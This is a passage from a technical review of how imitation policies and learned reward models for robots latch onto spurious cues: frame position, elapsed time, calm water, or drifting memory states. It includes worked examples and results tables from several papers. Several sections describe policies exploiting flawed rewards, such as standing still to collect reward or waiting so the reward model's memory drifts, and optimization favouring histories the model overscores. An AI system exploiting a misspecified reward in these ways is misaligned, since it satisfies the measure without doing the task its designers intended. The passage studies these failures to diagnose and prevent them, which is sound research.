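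On the drawer and marshmallow tasks, policies given a window of past frames did worse than policies given no history. With the marshmallows, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Using keyframes avoided much of this, but someone first had to decide which events mattered. Errors in detecting those events also lowered success. On the mug task, the success rate rose from 60% to 70% when the researchers supplied the right frame themselves.

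### Spurious features, hidden causes or distribution shift?

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. De Haan and colleagues treat them as mistakes about causes, describing the previous state and action as a confounder that causes both the brake light and the next action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that the policies in those experiments received all the relevant variables, so behavioural cloning would learn the right policy without any causal method if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert.

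They blame covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the right action for each input stays the same. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so braking once by mistake can lead to an input where the policy brakes again. If a policy makes mistakes on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, the worst-case number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the worst case is 100 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes didn't lead to more.

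Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- In the easy case, the network can represent the expert exactly, and more data is enough.
- In the hard case, the network can't represent the expert exactly and the expert never visits some states that the policy may reach. Someone then has to show the policy what to do there.
- In between, the network is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. A simulator can then show where the policy goes, and training can give more weight to the expert's steps in those places.

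They report that cloning gave reasonable results when they used stronger optimization and different networks to repeat experiments where it had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues. On seven standard control tasks, cloning usually came close to the expert. But those tasks didn't hide any of the state, so they provide little evidence about tasks that need memory.

Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind. The wind keeps pushing the craft left, so the recordings show more leftward movement when the craft is already on the left. A cloned policy may learn to steer left there.

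History can help remove this error. The craft's earlier position affects its current position but can't depend on a gust that came later. Swamy and colleagues therefore use the earlier position to predict the current one, which averages out the gust, and then train the policy to match the pilot's actions given the predicted position.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of hidden cause, something the expert knows and the learner has to infer. In its five-lever task, one lever is correct in each episode. The expert usually pulls it, and after each pull a noisy signal indicates whether the choice was right. The learner has the full history of pulls and signals.

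Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time, and the signal is right 60% of the time. A cloned policy pulls lever A at random and gets the signal "wrong". This should make A only two thirds (0.4/0.6) as likely to be correct as any other lever. But the policy learned from histories in which the expert chose every pull, so it also treats its own pull as evidence. An expert would be 76 times (0.95/0.0125) as likely to pull A if A were correct as if another lever were. The policy therefore assigns A about 51 times the probability of any other lever, despite the negative signal, and pulls it again. In one setting, Swamy and colleagues found that the cloned policy still succeeded only one time in five after 2,000 steps.

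They then tested simulated robots that had to run at a speed that the expert knew but the learner, at least at first, did not. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse. It caused no sharp decline with DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. After enough training, history improved DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions. The training data therefore affected whether history was useful.

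Later work mostly treats causal confusion among observed variables and hidden confounding as separate problems that can occur together. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this distinction, while *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts both in one framework by modelling the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of the braking and the light. In the original example, though, the hazard isn't hidden, because the camera shows the pedestrian.

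*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) distinguishes between unfamiliar situations, hidden confounders and changes in the environment itself. In an example with a single decision and no unfamiliar situations, methods designed for covariate shift learn the same wrong policy as ordinary behavioral cloning.

Much of the dispute is about terms. In the brake-light case, the policy learned to rely on a spurious feature, and covariate shift is why that matters once the policy is driving. Both sides can accept that more varied data would help. The practical disagreement is about hidden causes, where more data of the same kind would not fix the error.

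### What carries over to reward models

For reward models too, more varied comparisons can correct reliance on a clock, but they can't supply a missing input such as the spilled food. The copycat mechanism applies less well to them. A reward model's score normally doesn't become part of its next input, so the model can't get stuck repeating its own earlier output. It also learns from one label per pair of segments, so it has no previous label to copy at each step. The losses measured from copying in imitation learning are therefore poor estimates of how much history would hurt a reward model.

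A reward model has a different problem, because optimizing a policy against it favors inputs that the reward model scores too highly. An imitating policy reaches unfamiliar histories by accident, and its errors there may go in any direction. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 equally good histories with independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A history picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the highest-scoring one has an expected error of about +3.9. With a million histories, that rises to about +4.9. Real errors are rarely independent, and a policy can't reach every history, but the example shows why having more histories to choose from can make optimization more harmful even if the typical error stays the same.

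The argument about coverage applies to both. If a policy visits no step more than C times as often as the training data does, the reward model's average error on the policy's steps is at most C times its average error on the training data. There is no such limit if the policy reaches histories that the data never contain. The button-count experiment also shows that a network can extract the right fact about the past from familiar histories but fail to extract it from new ones. Giving the network the relevant fact as an input was more reliable, both for the oracle policies of Mark and colleagues and, with the "scratched" input, for the itch-scratching reward model of Tien and colleagues.

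DAgger's success with history is a reason to collect comparisons on the new policy's own behaviour, but Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds and still got a poor policy. One possible explanation is that DAgger's expert gives the right action at every step, whereas a comparison of two whole trajectories doesn't show which step, or which part of the history, made the difference.

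## Do reward models use step counts and frame positions as a shortcut?

Many recent reward models for robots receive the same kind of history as those imitating policies. They take a video of the attempt so far and output progress, a number that should rise from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is done. Researchers can get the training targets from successful demonstrations without asking anyone to judge them. In a demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the target t/T. The target therefore rises with the frame number in every training video, so a model could reach a low error by counting frames and ignoring the pictures.

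Most of these models learn from frame numbers or timestamps rather than from people's comparisons, so most of the evidence below is about models that are closely related to preference-based reward models but not the same. The main exception is the model in *Robometer*, which also learns by comparing whole trajectories.

### A dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and all the successful demonstrations have 100 frames. In a new attempt, the robot picks up the cup but drops it back onto the table at frame 60, and the empty arm carries on to the shelf. The table below compares the intended output with the outputs of two reward models that fit the demonstrations perfectly, one using the frame's position in the video and the other using the arm's pose.

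| Frame | Model using frame position | Model using arm pose | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

After the drop, the robot has to grasp the cup again, so progress should fall to about 0.2, but both models score the task as finished. Like the separate clock term discussed earlier, a score based only on frame position gives every attempt of the same length the same total, so a policy would learn nothing from it. Anyone using the score to select good attempts for further training would keep this failed attempt.

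A common test of progress models measures how well their output correlates with time in successful videos. A model that only counts frames would get a correlation of 1, so the test can detect this shortcut only if it also includes attempts that fail or go backwards.

### Shuffling the frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found this behaviour in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose image-and-text model that had not been trained to predict progress. They gave it robot videos and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. They hypothesise that the model learned to rely on chronological order from the videos in its general training.

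Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the order:

1. Reduce the video to 30 frames.
2. Show the model the task description and the first frame.
3. Show it the frames in random order and ask for a completion percentage for each. The model can use all the frames and its own earlier answers.
4. Put the percentages back in chronological order.

The first frame stays in place because many videos look equally plausible in reverse. Without a known starting point, the model could not tell whether a robot was opening a door or closing it. The positions of the other frames in the prompt no longer indicate when they occurred, so if the model's percentages rise once the frames are put back in chronological order, it must have based them on the pictures.

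To test this, Ma and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts. When the frames were shuffled, the correlation between percentage and time was distributed differently in the two groups, with a wide spread for failures. Without shuffling, the two distributions looked largely the same, because the percentages rose for failures too. The paper gives these results as histograms without summary figures, so the size of the difference is hard to state. Ma and colleagues also used the shuffled version to detect success in six simulated tasks. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking a model directly whether the robot had succeeded. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the two methods also involve asking the model different questions.

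Scoring each frame separately did not work as an alternative. On one set of demonstrations, the scores had an average correlation with time of −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method. The model therefore needed the other frames to score any one of them, even though their order biased its scores.

### Rewinding successful videos

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a progress model on demonstrations and tried to block the same shortcut in two ways. First, they added a positional embedding, which is a set of numbers that marks an input's place in a transformer's sequence, only to the first frame. They expected the model to read progress from these numbers if every frame had them, but a model without any information about order may confuse pushing with pulling.

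This makes position harder to use but doesn't necessarily hide it. When the model scores frame t, it still receives t frames. If it averaged them evenly, the marked first frame would make up 1/t of the average, and a network could in principle recover t from that fraction.

The second countermeasure changes the training data. The demonstrations contained no failures, so the researchers made simulated failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the video reverses just as a robot is closing its hand around a cup, the robot appears to let go and move away.

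Let R(o_1 … o_t, z) be the model's output after t frames, where z is the instruction. The basic loss is

Σ_{t=1..T} (R(o_1 … o_t, z) − t/T)² + Σ_{t=1..T} R(o′_1 … o′_t, z)²,

where o′ is a video of a different task, for which the target is always 0. To make a rewound video, the researchers choose a random frame i, play the video forwards to that frame, and then play k frames backwards. The added loss is

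Σ_{t=1..i} (R(o_1 … o_t, z) − t/T)² + Σ_{t=1..k} (R(o_1 … o_i, o_{i−1} … o_{i−t}, z) − (i−t)/T)².

With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 30, the targets rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.30. A model that counts frames predicts a continued rise to 0.90 at the last frame. Its average squared error over the rewound part is about 0.13, whereas it had no error on the original demonstrations.

However, the model that uses the arm's pose still has no error. In a rewound video, the arm and the cup move back together, so the pose still matches the target. Rewinding penalizes frame counting, but it can't teach a model what to do when the arm keeps moving without the cup.

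Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. For each task, they took two failed, two nearly successful and two successful attempts from policies at different stages of learning. They checked whether the average reward ranked the three groups correctly, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse.

| Version | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Average reward gap between neighbouring groups |
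|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| No extra wordings of the instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Marking every frame improved the correlation with time in successful videos but worsened the ranking of attempts. We would expect this pattern if the model relied more on position, and the researchers likewise suggest that it learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input. The difference is small, though. Swapping two neighbouring groups lowers a task's rank correlation by 0.5, so a fall from 0.82 to 0.71 is equivalent to about four such swaps across the 17 tasks.

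Removing the rewound videos had a larger effect, equivalent to about nine swaps. But it also lowered the correlation with time in successful videos, which should not happen if the model had only come to rely more on position. Removing the extra wordings, which have nothing to do with time, hurt the ranking almost as much. Rewinding evidently helps the model rank failures, but only part of the benefit may come from blocking the position shortcut.

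### Uneven gaps, random order and hidden estimates

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a model on about three million video clips to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The targets come from timestamps. The model receives eight frames from a clip and estimates the time remaining at each. It also predicts the time difference between neighbouring frames in the order shown, which is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video.

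Suppose a clip lasts 70 seconds and the eight frames are evenly spaced. If they appear in order, the correct estimates are 70, 60, 50 and so on down to 0. A model could get them right in several ways without judging each picture. It could link each position in the sequence to a typical value, use the regular gaps of 10 seconds, or compute the first two estimates and continue the series. The researchers used a separate countermeasure for each:

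- For sequence position, they change the order of the frames. Half of the training sequences are in random order, and the rest mostly move forwards with occasional jumps back.
- For regular gaps, they choose the frames at irregular times.
- For continuing a series, they use "value isolation". The network computes each estimate in its own group of internal slots. During training, no group can read from another, and later frames can't read from earlier groups either, which would pass the information on indirectly.

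Evenly spaced frames can remain a problem after shuffling. In the 70-second clip, the correct answers are still 0, 10, 20 and so on, but in an unknown order. Once the model infers the frames' order and the gap between them, it can fill in the rest of the numbers without estimating how much of the task is left in each frame.

To measure each component's effect, Huang and colleagues removed one at a time and tested each version of the model on real-robot attempts that people had graded as failed, suboptimal or successful. Each attempt's score was the negative of the time the model estimated was remaining at the last frame. They compared the scores with the human grades using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A model that used only position would give every final frame the same score, so all pairs would be tied and τ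 would be 0. The last column converts τ to the share of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties.

| Version | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 | 85% |
| No shuffling | 0.159 | 58% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 | 60% |
| No value isolation | 0.611 | 81% |
| No language training | 0.622 | 81% |
| No prediction of time differences | 0.578 | 79% |

Without either shuffling or irregular spacing, the model was only slightly better than guessing at telling failed attempts from better ones. Both changes lowered the score on all six robot datasets. This is the strongest evidence that the way frames are sampled and ordered can determine whether a progress model recognizes failure. It doesn't fully separate the explanations, because removing shuffling gives the model a usable position cue and also removes every example in which time runs backwards, so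 the model loses practice at recognizing lost progress.

The evidence for value isolation is weaker. Most of its average benefit came from two datasets that, according to *Robometer*, contain 27 and 30 attempts. On the largest dataset, which has 304 attempts, the model did slightly better without isolation (0.476 against 0.450). The researchers switched isolation off when using the finished model, which raised the average from 0.646 to 0.704. Earlier estimates can therefore provide useful context once the model has learned not to depend on them.

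All these scores depend on the last frame, so they measure how well the model recognizes failed attempts, not whether its output falls at the moment something goes wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their only evidence about reversals is one real video, in which their model's output dropped sharply as the robot moved away from its goal while the *Robometer* model's output stayed fairly flat. In an example from *Robometer*, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, and the *Robometer* model's estimate fell sharply while a competitor's stayed high. Each paper's example favours its own model, and neither tests a particular countermeasure.

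Huang and colleagues also compare their score of 0.704 with 0.655 for the full model from *Robometer* and 0.292 for a version of that model trained only on progress. The comparison shows that a model can rank attempts well without any preference labels. It can't show how much blocking shortcuts contributed, because the models also differ in size, starting network, training data and target, and only RynnValue's scoring automatically gives a low score to videos that don't seem to match the instruction.

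### Does comparing whole trajectories help?

Training on comparisons doesn't remove the shortcut by itself. Some methods, such as Rank2Reward (2024), learn rewards by comparing frames from the same successful video and treating the later frame as better. A model could get every one of these comparisons right using only the frame number, just as it could match every progress target.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, the Video-Language Critic, after training it on the same successful demonstrations as one version of their own model. In successful videos, its output correlated with time at 0.62, the highest of any competing method. But its ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts scored −0.18, slightly worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that it relied on frame position, although the test doesn't establish which cue it used.

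Comparisons between whole trajectories can provide different information. The model in *Robometer* receives two videos and an instruction and predicts which video better completes the task. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't prefer one because it is longer. A score based only on position is the same for both, which leaves the model guessing. The comparisons come from three sources:

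- a successful video and a rewound version of it
- a video of the right task and one of a different task
- a successful attempt and a failed or less complete one.

In the cup example, a rewound video rules out frame counting but not reliance on the arm's pose. Comparing a success with the attempt where the cup was dropped rules out both, because the frame numbers and arm movements match and only the cup differs. This is a reason to include real failures as well as rewound successes, and it fits Tian and colleagues' finding that showing a reward model real failures brought its rankings closer to people's.

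*Robometer* measured the effect of adding comparisons and then failures to a model trained on progress targets. The first three rows of the table cover simulated tasks that were not in the training data, and the last three cover real robots.

| Test and training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
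| Simulation, with comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Simulation, with comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Real robots, progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Real robots, with comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Real robots, with comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On real robots, the three models' rewards correlated almost equally with time, but the models differed greatly in how well they recognized failures. The model trained only on progress had a correlation of 0.93, yet its rewards for success and failure differed by an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on comparisons improved the ranking even when the data contained no failed attempts, and including failed attempts improved it further.

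Failure data may help less elsewhere than it did with the simulated failures. The researchers made both the training and test failures by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations, so the model may have learned to recognize that particular kind of failure. Adding the failures also more than doubled the training data. The smaller gain on real robots is a better guide to how much failure data would help with new kinds of failure.

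These results don't show that the position shortcut caused the original errors either. Training on comparisons could help a model notice a dropped object or a half-closed drawer even if it had never relied on frame position. The comparisons also train a separate output of the network. The progress output, which provides the reward, benefits only because the two outputs share most of their internal features, so the network could in principle compare videos correctly and still rely on position when estimating progress.

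The benefit of comparisons also depends on how the model makes them. When the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula, with a separate score for each video, τ on the real-robot test fell from 0.643 to 0.325, about the same as for training on progress alone. The gap between success and failure fell less, from 0.320 to 0.242. They attribute the better results of their preferred version to its network, which processes both videos together. Most preference-based reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, so they may not gain as much from comparisons as the table shows.

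How a trained model receives its history can also limit the shortcut. In real-robot experiments, Huang and colleagues scored each moment using four evenly spaced frames from the history up to that point, so the current frame was always in the fourth position, at step 10 as well as at step 90. A model that relied only on position would give a constant output after the cup fell. That output would be useless as a reward, but it wouldn't rise just because time had passed.

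### When time is part of the task

The order of frames can be a causal feature. A video of someone opening a door contains nearly the same pictures as a video of someone closing it, so a reward model needs their order to distinguish the two. GVL and ReWiND both handle this by identifying the first frame, but that is not enough for tasks with repeated movements. Ma and colleagues note that their way of testing a model suits tasks with a single natural order of frames, and that tasks such as wiping or stirring may be hard to judge.

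Suppose the instruction is to stir a pot three times. After shuffling, frames from three turns of the spoon may look the same as frames from one slow turn. Even in the right order, eight evenly spaced frames can distinguish only up to three turns, because each of the seven gaps between them must cover less than half a turn for the direction to be clear. Four turns forwards would look the same as three turns backwards. *Robometer* includes demonstrations of tasks such as stirring three times to help its model track repeated movements, but acknowledges that using only some of the frames limits the model's memory of specific past events.

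In other tasks, elapsed time determines success, as in the timer task of Early and colleagues. If a robot has to take a tea bag out after three minutes, a picture of the cup after one minute may look much like a picture after three. The reward model therefore needs the elapsed time as an input. It also needs training examples in which the robot removes the bag too early and too late, because if every demonstration succeeds, the right moment always comes at the same point in the video.

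## Can earlier events and memory states mislead a reward model?

A frame number records only how much time has passed. Other history features record what the agent did earlier, such as whether it picked up a key, so a policy can change them through its actions. Some of these features are visible in the environment, while others exist only in a memory that the reward model learns to maintain.

### Still water

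In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a glass of water is a visible memory state. The water settles only when the agent stays put, so a single observation shows whether the agent has moved recently. A reward model can use this piece of history without receiving any earlier observations.

Suppose the goal is 12 steps away, an episode lasts 30 steps, and the true reward is 1 for each step at the goal. In the recordings, the water is calm only at the goal. A learned reward that gives 1 − c for each step at the goal and c for each step with calm water fits the recordings equally well for any c between 0 and 1. Walking to the goal earns 18 for every such c. Standing still from the start keeps the water calm and earns 30c, which is more than 18 when c exceeds 0.6, although the true return is 0.

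If c is 0.5, walking to the goal is still the best policy, but reinforcement learning may not find it. Standing still gives the agent reward immediately, whereas an agent that starts walking loses the reward for calm water until it arrives.

The researchers made the recordings with three versions of an agent: almost random, intermediate and expert. They limited trajectories with low returns to 10% of the data to imitate real settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare. This also limits the number of examples in which the water is calm away from the goal.

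The table gives the true return in the three water tasks, with standard deviations over five seeds. IMPEC is the researchers' own method. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better.

| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Random obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
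| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |

In the lava task, each step on lava lowers the return by 1. If the highest possible return is about 20, as IMPEC's results suggest, the five returns under standard learning vary too much for all of them to be zero or above. So at least one agent probably spent time on the lava, where the water also settles if the agent stops.

The researchers expected random obstacles to make the water less misleading, because an obstacle sometimes stops a recorded agent away from the goal. Standard learning still had a low average return and a wide spread. The low average may partly reflect a harder task, since IMPEC's return was also lower with the obstacles.

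### Choosing which trajectories to compare

IMPEC stands for Information-Guided Preference Chain. In the water tasks, standard learning received 300 comparisons between randomly chosen trajectories. IMPEC received 150 and used another 150 questions to build a ranking of up to 30 trajectories:

1. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The algorithm draws ten versions of the model from this distribution.
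2. The algorithm uses these versions to estimate how much each unranked trajectory's place in the ranking would reveal about the weights, and picks the most informative trajectory.
3. The labeler compares that trajectory with others already in the ranking, starting near the place the model predicts, until its position is clear. Equally good trajectories share a place.
4. The algorithm derives a preference between the new trajectory and every other one in the ranking, then continues training on the larger dataset.

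Placing a trajectory in a ranking of 30 by repeated halving takes about five questions, and a complete ranking without ties determines the results of all 435 pairwise comparisons. If some versions of the model reward calm water and others reward the goal, they will give different scores to a trajectory that stopped somewhere other than the goal, so it is a good one to ask about. But the algorithm can only choose from existing recordings, so it can't help if every recorded agent stopped at the goal.

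The researchers describe the statistical evidence for IMPEC as not particularly strong. Only one of the benchmark's six tasks had a p-value below 0.05, and the spurious cue in that task was the goal's usual location, not anything about the past. In a further test with 25 seeds, they counted the policies with an average return of 10 or less. IMPEC had two and standard learning had six (p = 0.082). IMPEC had four without active selection and three without the derived preferences. These differences are too small to show which component matters.

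Standard learning also improved with more data. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the spread between seeds fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500. The recordings therefore probably contained enough counterexamples to correct the reward, but random sampling needed many comparisons to find them.

### What a learned memory contained

In Early and colleagues' tasks, the state doesn't include the relevant history, so the reward model has to build its own memory. Besides the timer and key tasks described earlier, there are three others. In one, the treasure zone moves from side to side. In another, each step in the treasure zone gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The last is a version of Lunar Lander in which the craft must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

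The researchers used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which updates a memory at each step. They limited this memory to two numbers, enough for all five tasks, so that they could plot it. For each task except Lunar Lander, the data consisted of 5,000 trajectories of random actions, selected for variety and labelled with their true returns. The table shows the mean squared errors on new trajectories in the key task.

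| Reward model | Error in total return | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, trained to output only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, trained to output a reward at each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| As above, with direct access to the current state | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Memory reduced the error in the return by about 95%. The model with the most accurate returns had never produced step rewards during training, so the researchers calculated them afterwards from the change in its predicted total. But these step rewards were, on average, almost as inaccurate as those of the model without memory. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) explains that a model trained on comparisons can also get the trajectories' totals right but credit the wrong steps, and that such a reward won't generalize to new behaviour.

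Plots of the fourth model's memory mostly look as one would hope. In the timer task, the memory states follow a curve through time, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward. In the key task, the states before and after collecting the key form separate groups.

Within those groups, the memory states also differ by which side of the square the agent started on. The starting side doesn't affect the true reward, so the memory contained irrelevant information, but the plots don't show that this did any harm. When the researchers ran two agents on good routes from opposite sides, the memory states started apart but then followed very similar paths. The policy also can't choose its starting side, so a reward based only on that side would not favour any behaviour.

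A different check did reveal an error. The researchers wrote a path in which an agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there until the episode ends. The memory drifted from the states for "in the treasure zone without the key" to those for "with the key", and the model began to give reward.

Early and colleagues call this causal confusion and suspect that their method of selecting trajectories caused it. Half of the training trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but the method did not ensure that the data included long visits without it. Time spent in the treasure zone could therefore predict having the key. The model with this flaw had the most accurate rewards of the ten they trained with that design, so ordinary test error did not reveal the problem.

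This is unusually direct evidence of a memory state misleading a reward model, but it comes from one hand-written path, and the labels were numerical returns, not comparisons. It also doesn't show that a policy trained on this reward would wait in the treasure zone without the key.

### Giving the memory to the policy

Early and colleagues gave the policy the learned memory state as well as the reward. Agents that received only the current state did poorly even with the true reward.

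The reward model computes its memory from the agent's states and actions, so the policy can influence the memory as well as read it. Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to memory states with high rewards. If the memory is accurate, the policy can reach the "has key" state only by fetching the key. But if waiting in the treasure zone also produces that state, the policy may learn to wait instead.

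Whether the agent fetches the key depends on how long each option takes. Suppose fetching the key delays the agent's arrival at the treasure by 8 steps. If the memory takes 20 steps to drift, the agent collects more learned reward by fetching the key. If the drift takes 5 steps, the agent collects more by going straight to the treasure and waiting. Hiding the memory from the policy would not remove this incentive, because the policy could still learn to go to the treasure and stay there.

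Despite these risks, agents trained with the fourth type of reward model did well. Their true returns came closest to those of agents that received the true reward and the true memory, and were higher in the timer task and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, the learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hovering zone, although the true reward was the same throughout. This error may have helped, because a craft near the top is less likely to fall out of the zone by accident.

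The Lunar Lander results cover only the better half of the reward models. Early and colleagues selected these models by comparing their step rewards with the true ones. This comparison would not be possible if the true reward were unknown.

### Memory learned from human comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained reward models with memory on human comparisons. The researchers did the labelling themselves, watching pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots. Their model scores a segment by a weighted sum,

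score = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_H·r_H,

where the reward r_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The difference between two scores then gives the probability of a preference, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights come from attention, a mechanism by which a network decides how much each part of its input should count. They allow a brief event such as a fall to matter more than many ordinary steps.

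Kim and colleagues compared this model with an LSTM of the kind Early and colleagues used and with a standard model without memory, training all three on the same comparisons. They then repeated the experiment with labels from a program that added up the tasks' own rewards. The table gives the resulting policies' average scores in three groups of four datasets. Higher scores are better, and those for the robot arm are success rates.

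| Tasks and source of labels | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Policy trained on the task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Maze, program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Walking and hopping, program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm, program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

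The rows for the program are more informative here because its labels didn't depend on history, so history could not supply a missing causal feature. The Preference Transformer still did at least as well on average as the model without memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helped it learn a reward that is easier for a policy to follow. These results count against the idea that giving a reward model history usually makes it worse.

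With human labels, the LSTM did worse than the model without memory on six of the 12 datasets. When the task was to move a can with the robot arm and the training recordings came from operators of mixed skill, its success rate was 30.5%, compared with 47.5% for the model without memory. Spurious history cues could explain this, but the LSTM may also just have been harder to train. As in the itch-scratching task, having the relevant history doesn't ensure that a model uses it well.

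This comes close to the missing experiment described earlier, because the models learn from the same preference comparisons but differ in their access to history. However, they also differ in network design, and only one uses attention weights. The policies learned from fixed recordings, so they had little opportunity to search for unusual histories with a high learned reward.

In a further test, which collected new behaviour and used 300 human comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned double backflips from the Preference Transformer's reward. It failed to learn them from a reward without memory, which can't count rotations.

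### Do the attention weights pick out the right events?

Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for one successful and one failed segment from a maze. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These examples suggest that the model had found important moments, but they don't show how much weight it would give to, for example, a harmless event that usually came just before a fall.

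Another problem is that the comparisons determine the weighted sum of rewards, but the policy receives only the rewards r_t, without the weights. Suppose a four-step segment has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, where the last step is a fall, and weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Its weighted score is −0.4, so the model correctly ranks it below an uneventful segment with a score of 0. But its unweighted rewards add up to 2, so a policy trained on them would prefer the segment with the fall. This example is constructed, and the good results in the table suggest that such reversals weren't common in those tasks.

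There appears to be no published test of whether these weights still pick out the right events when the histories differ from the training data. The same is true of reward machines learned from preferences, the models with a fixed number of memory states that Rens and Raskin used for the treasure map. However, research on reward machines explains some ways memory can go wrong.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how to learn such a machine from comparisons. The algorithm, REMAP, queries a teacher about which of two sequences of events is better, or whether they are equally good. Once REMAP has a candidate machine, the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a sequence that it gets wrong, together with the right value. In the key task, a first candidate might give reward for any visit to the treasure, and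 the teacher would then return a visit made without the key.

If the teacher is consistent and can find an error whenever one exists, REMAP is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine. This machine separates two histories only if they can lead to different values, now or after the same later events, so it would not have separate memory states for agents that started on the left and on the right.

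A person can't check every possible history, so Hsiung and colleagues also tested a version that checks a random sample. This version guarantees only that, with high probability, the machine is right on most sequences. That offers little protection against a policy that seeks out the rare sequences where the machine is wrong.

Noisy data can give a learned reward machine memory states it doesn't need. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that machines learned from noisy rewards tend to become impractically large because they overfit the noise. If two identical sequences receive different rewards, no ordinary reward machine can fit both. A simple remedy is to repeat each sequence several times and average the rewards before constructing the machine. People also give inconsistent answers, so a machine learned from their comparisons could have a similar problem.

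*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) addresses an error much like the drift in the key task. Removing repeated observations from the training sequences saves computation. But when the machine is in use, the agent may make the same observation many times in a row, and each repetition may change the memory in an unintended way. The researchers prevent this with a rule that the machine can't enter and leave a memory state on the same observation. A similar rule could stop the memory from drifting while an agent waits in the treasure zone, but it would also stop the machine from counting repeated observations, which the charging task requires.

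Another approach is to work out which histories the data must contain. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, do this for reward machines learned from an agent's states and policy instead of from preferences. Where the data are insufficient, their algorithm queries for extensions of existing trajectories. So far they have demonstrated it only in grid worlds.

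### When the labeler's memory is part of the label

A reward model's history may also include the labeler's experience of watching a clip. *PREFAB* (2026) describes the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end rather than its average.

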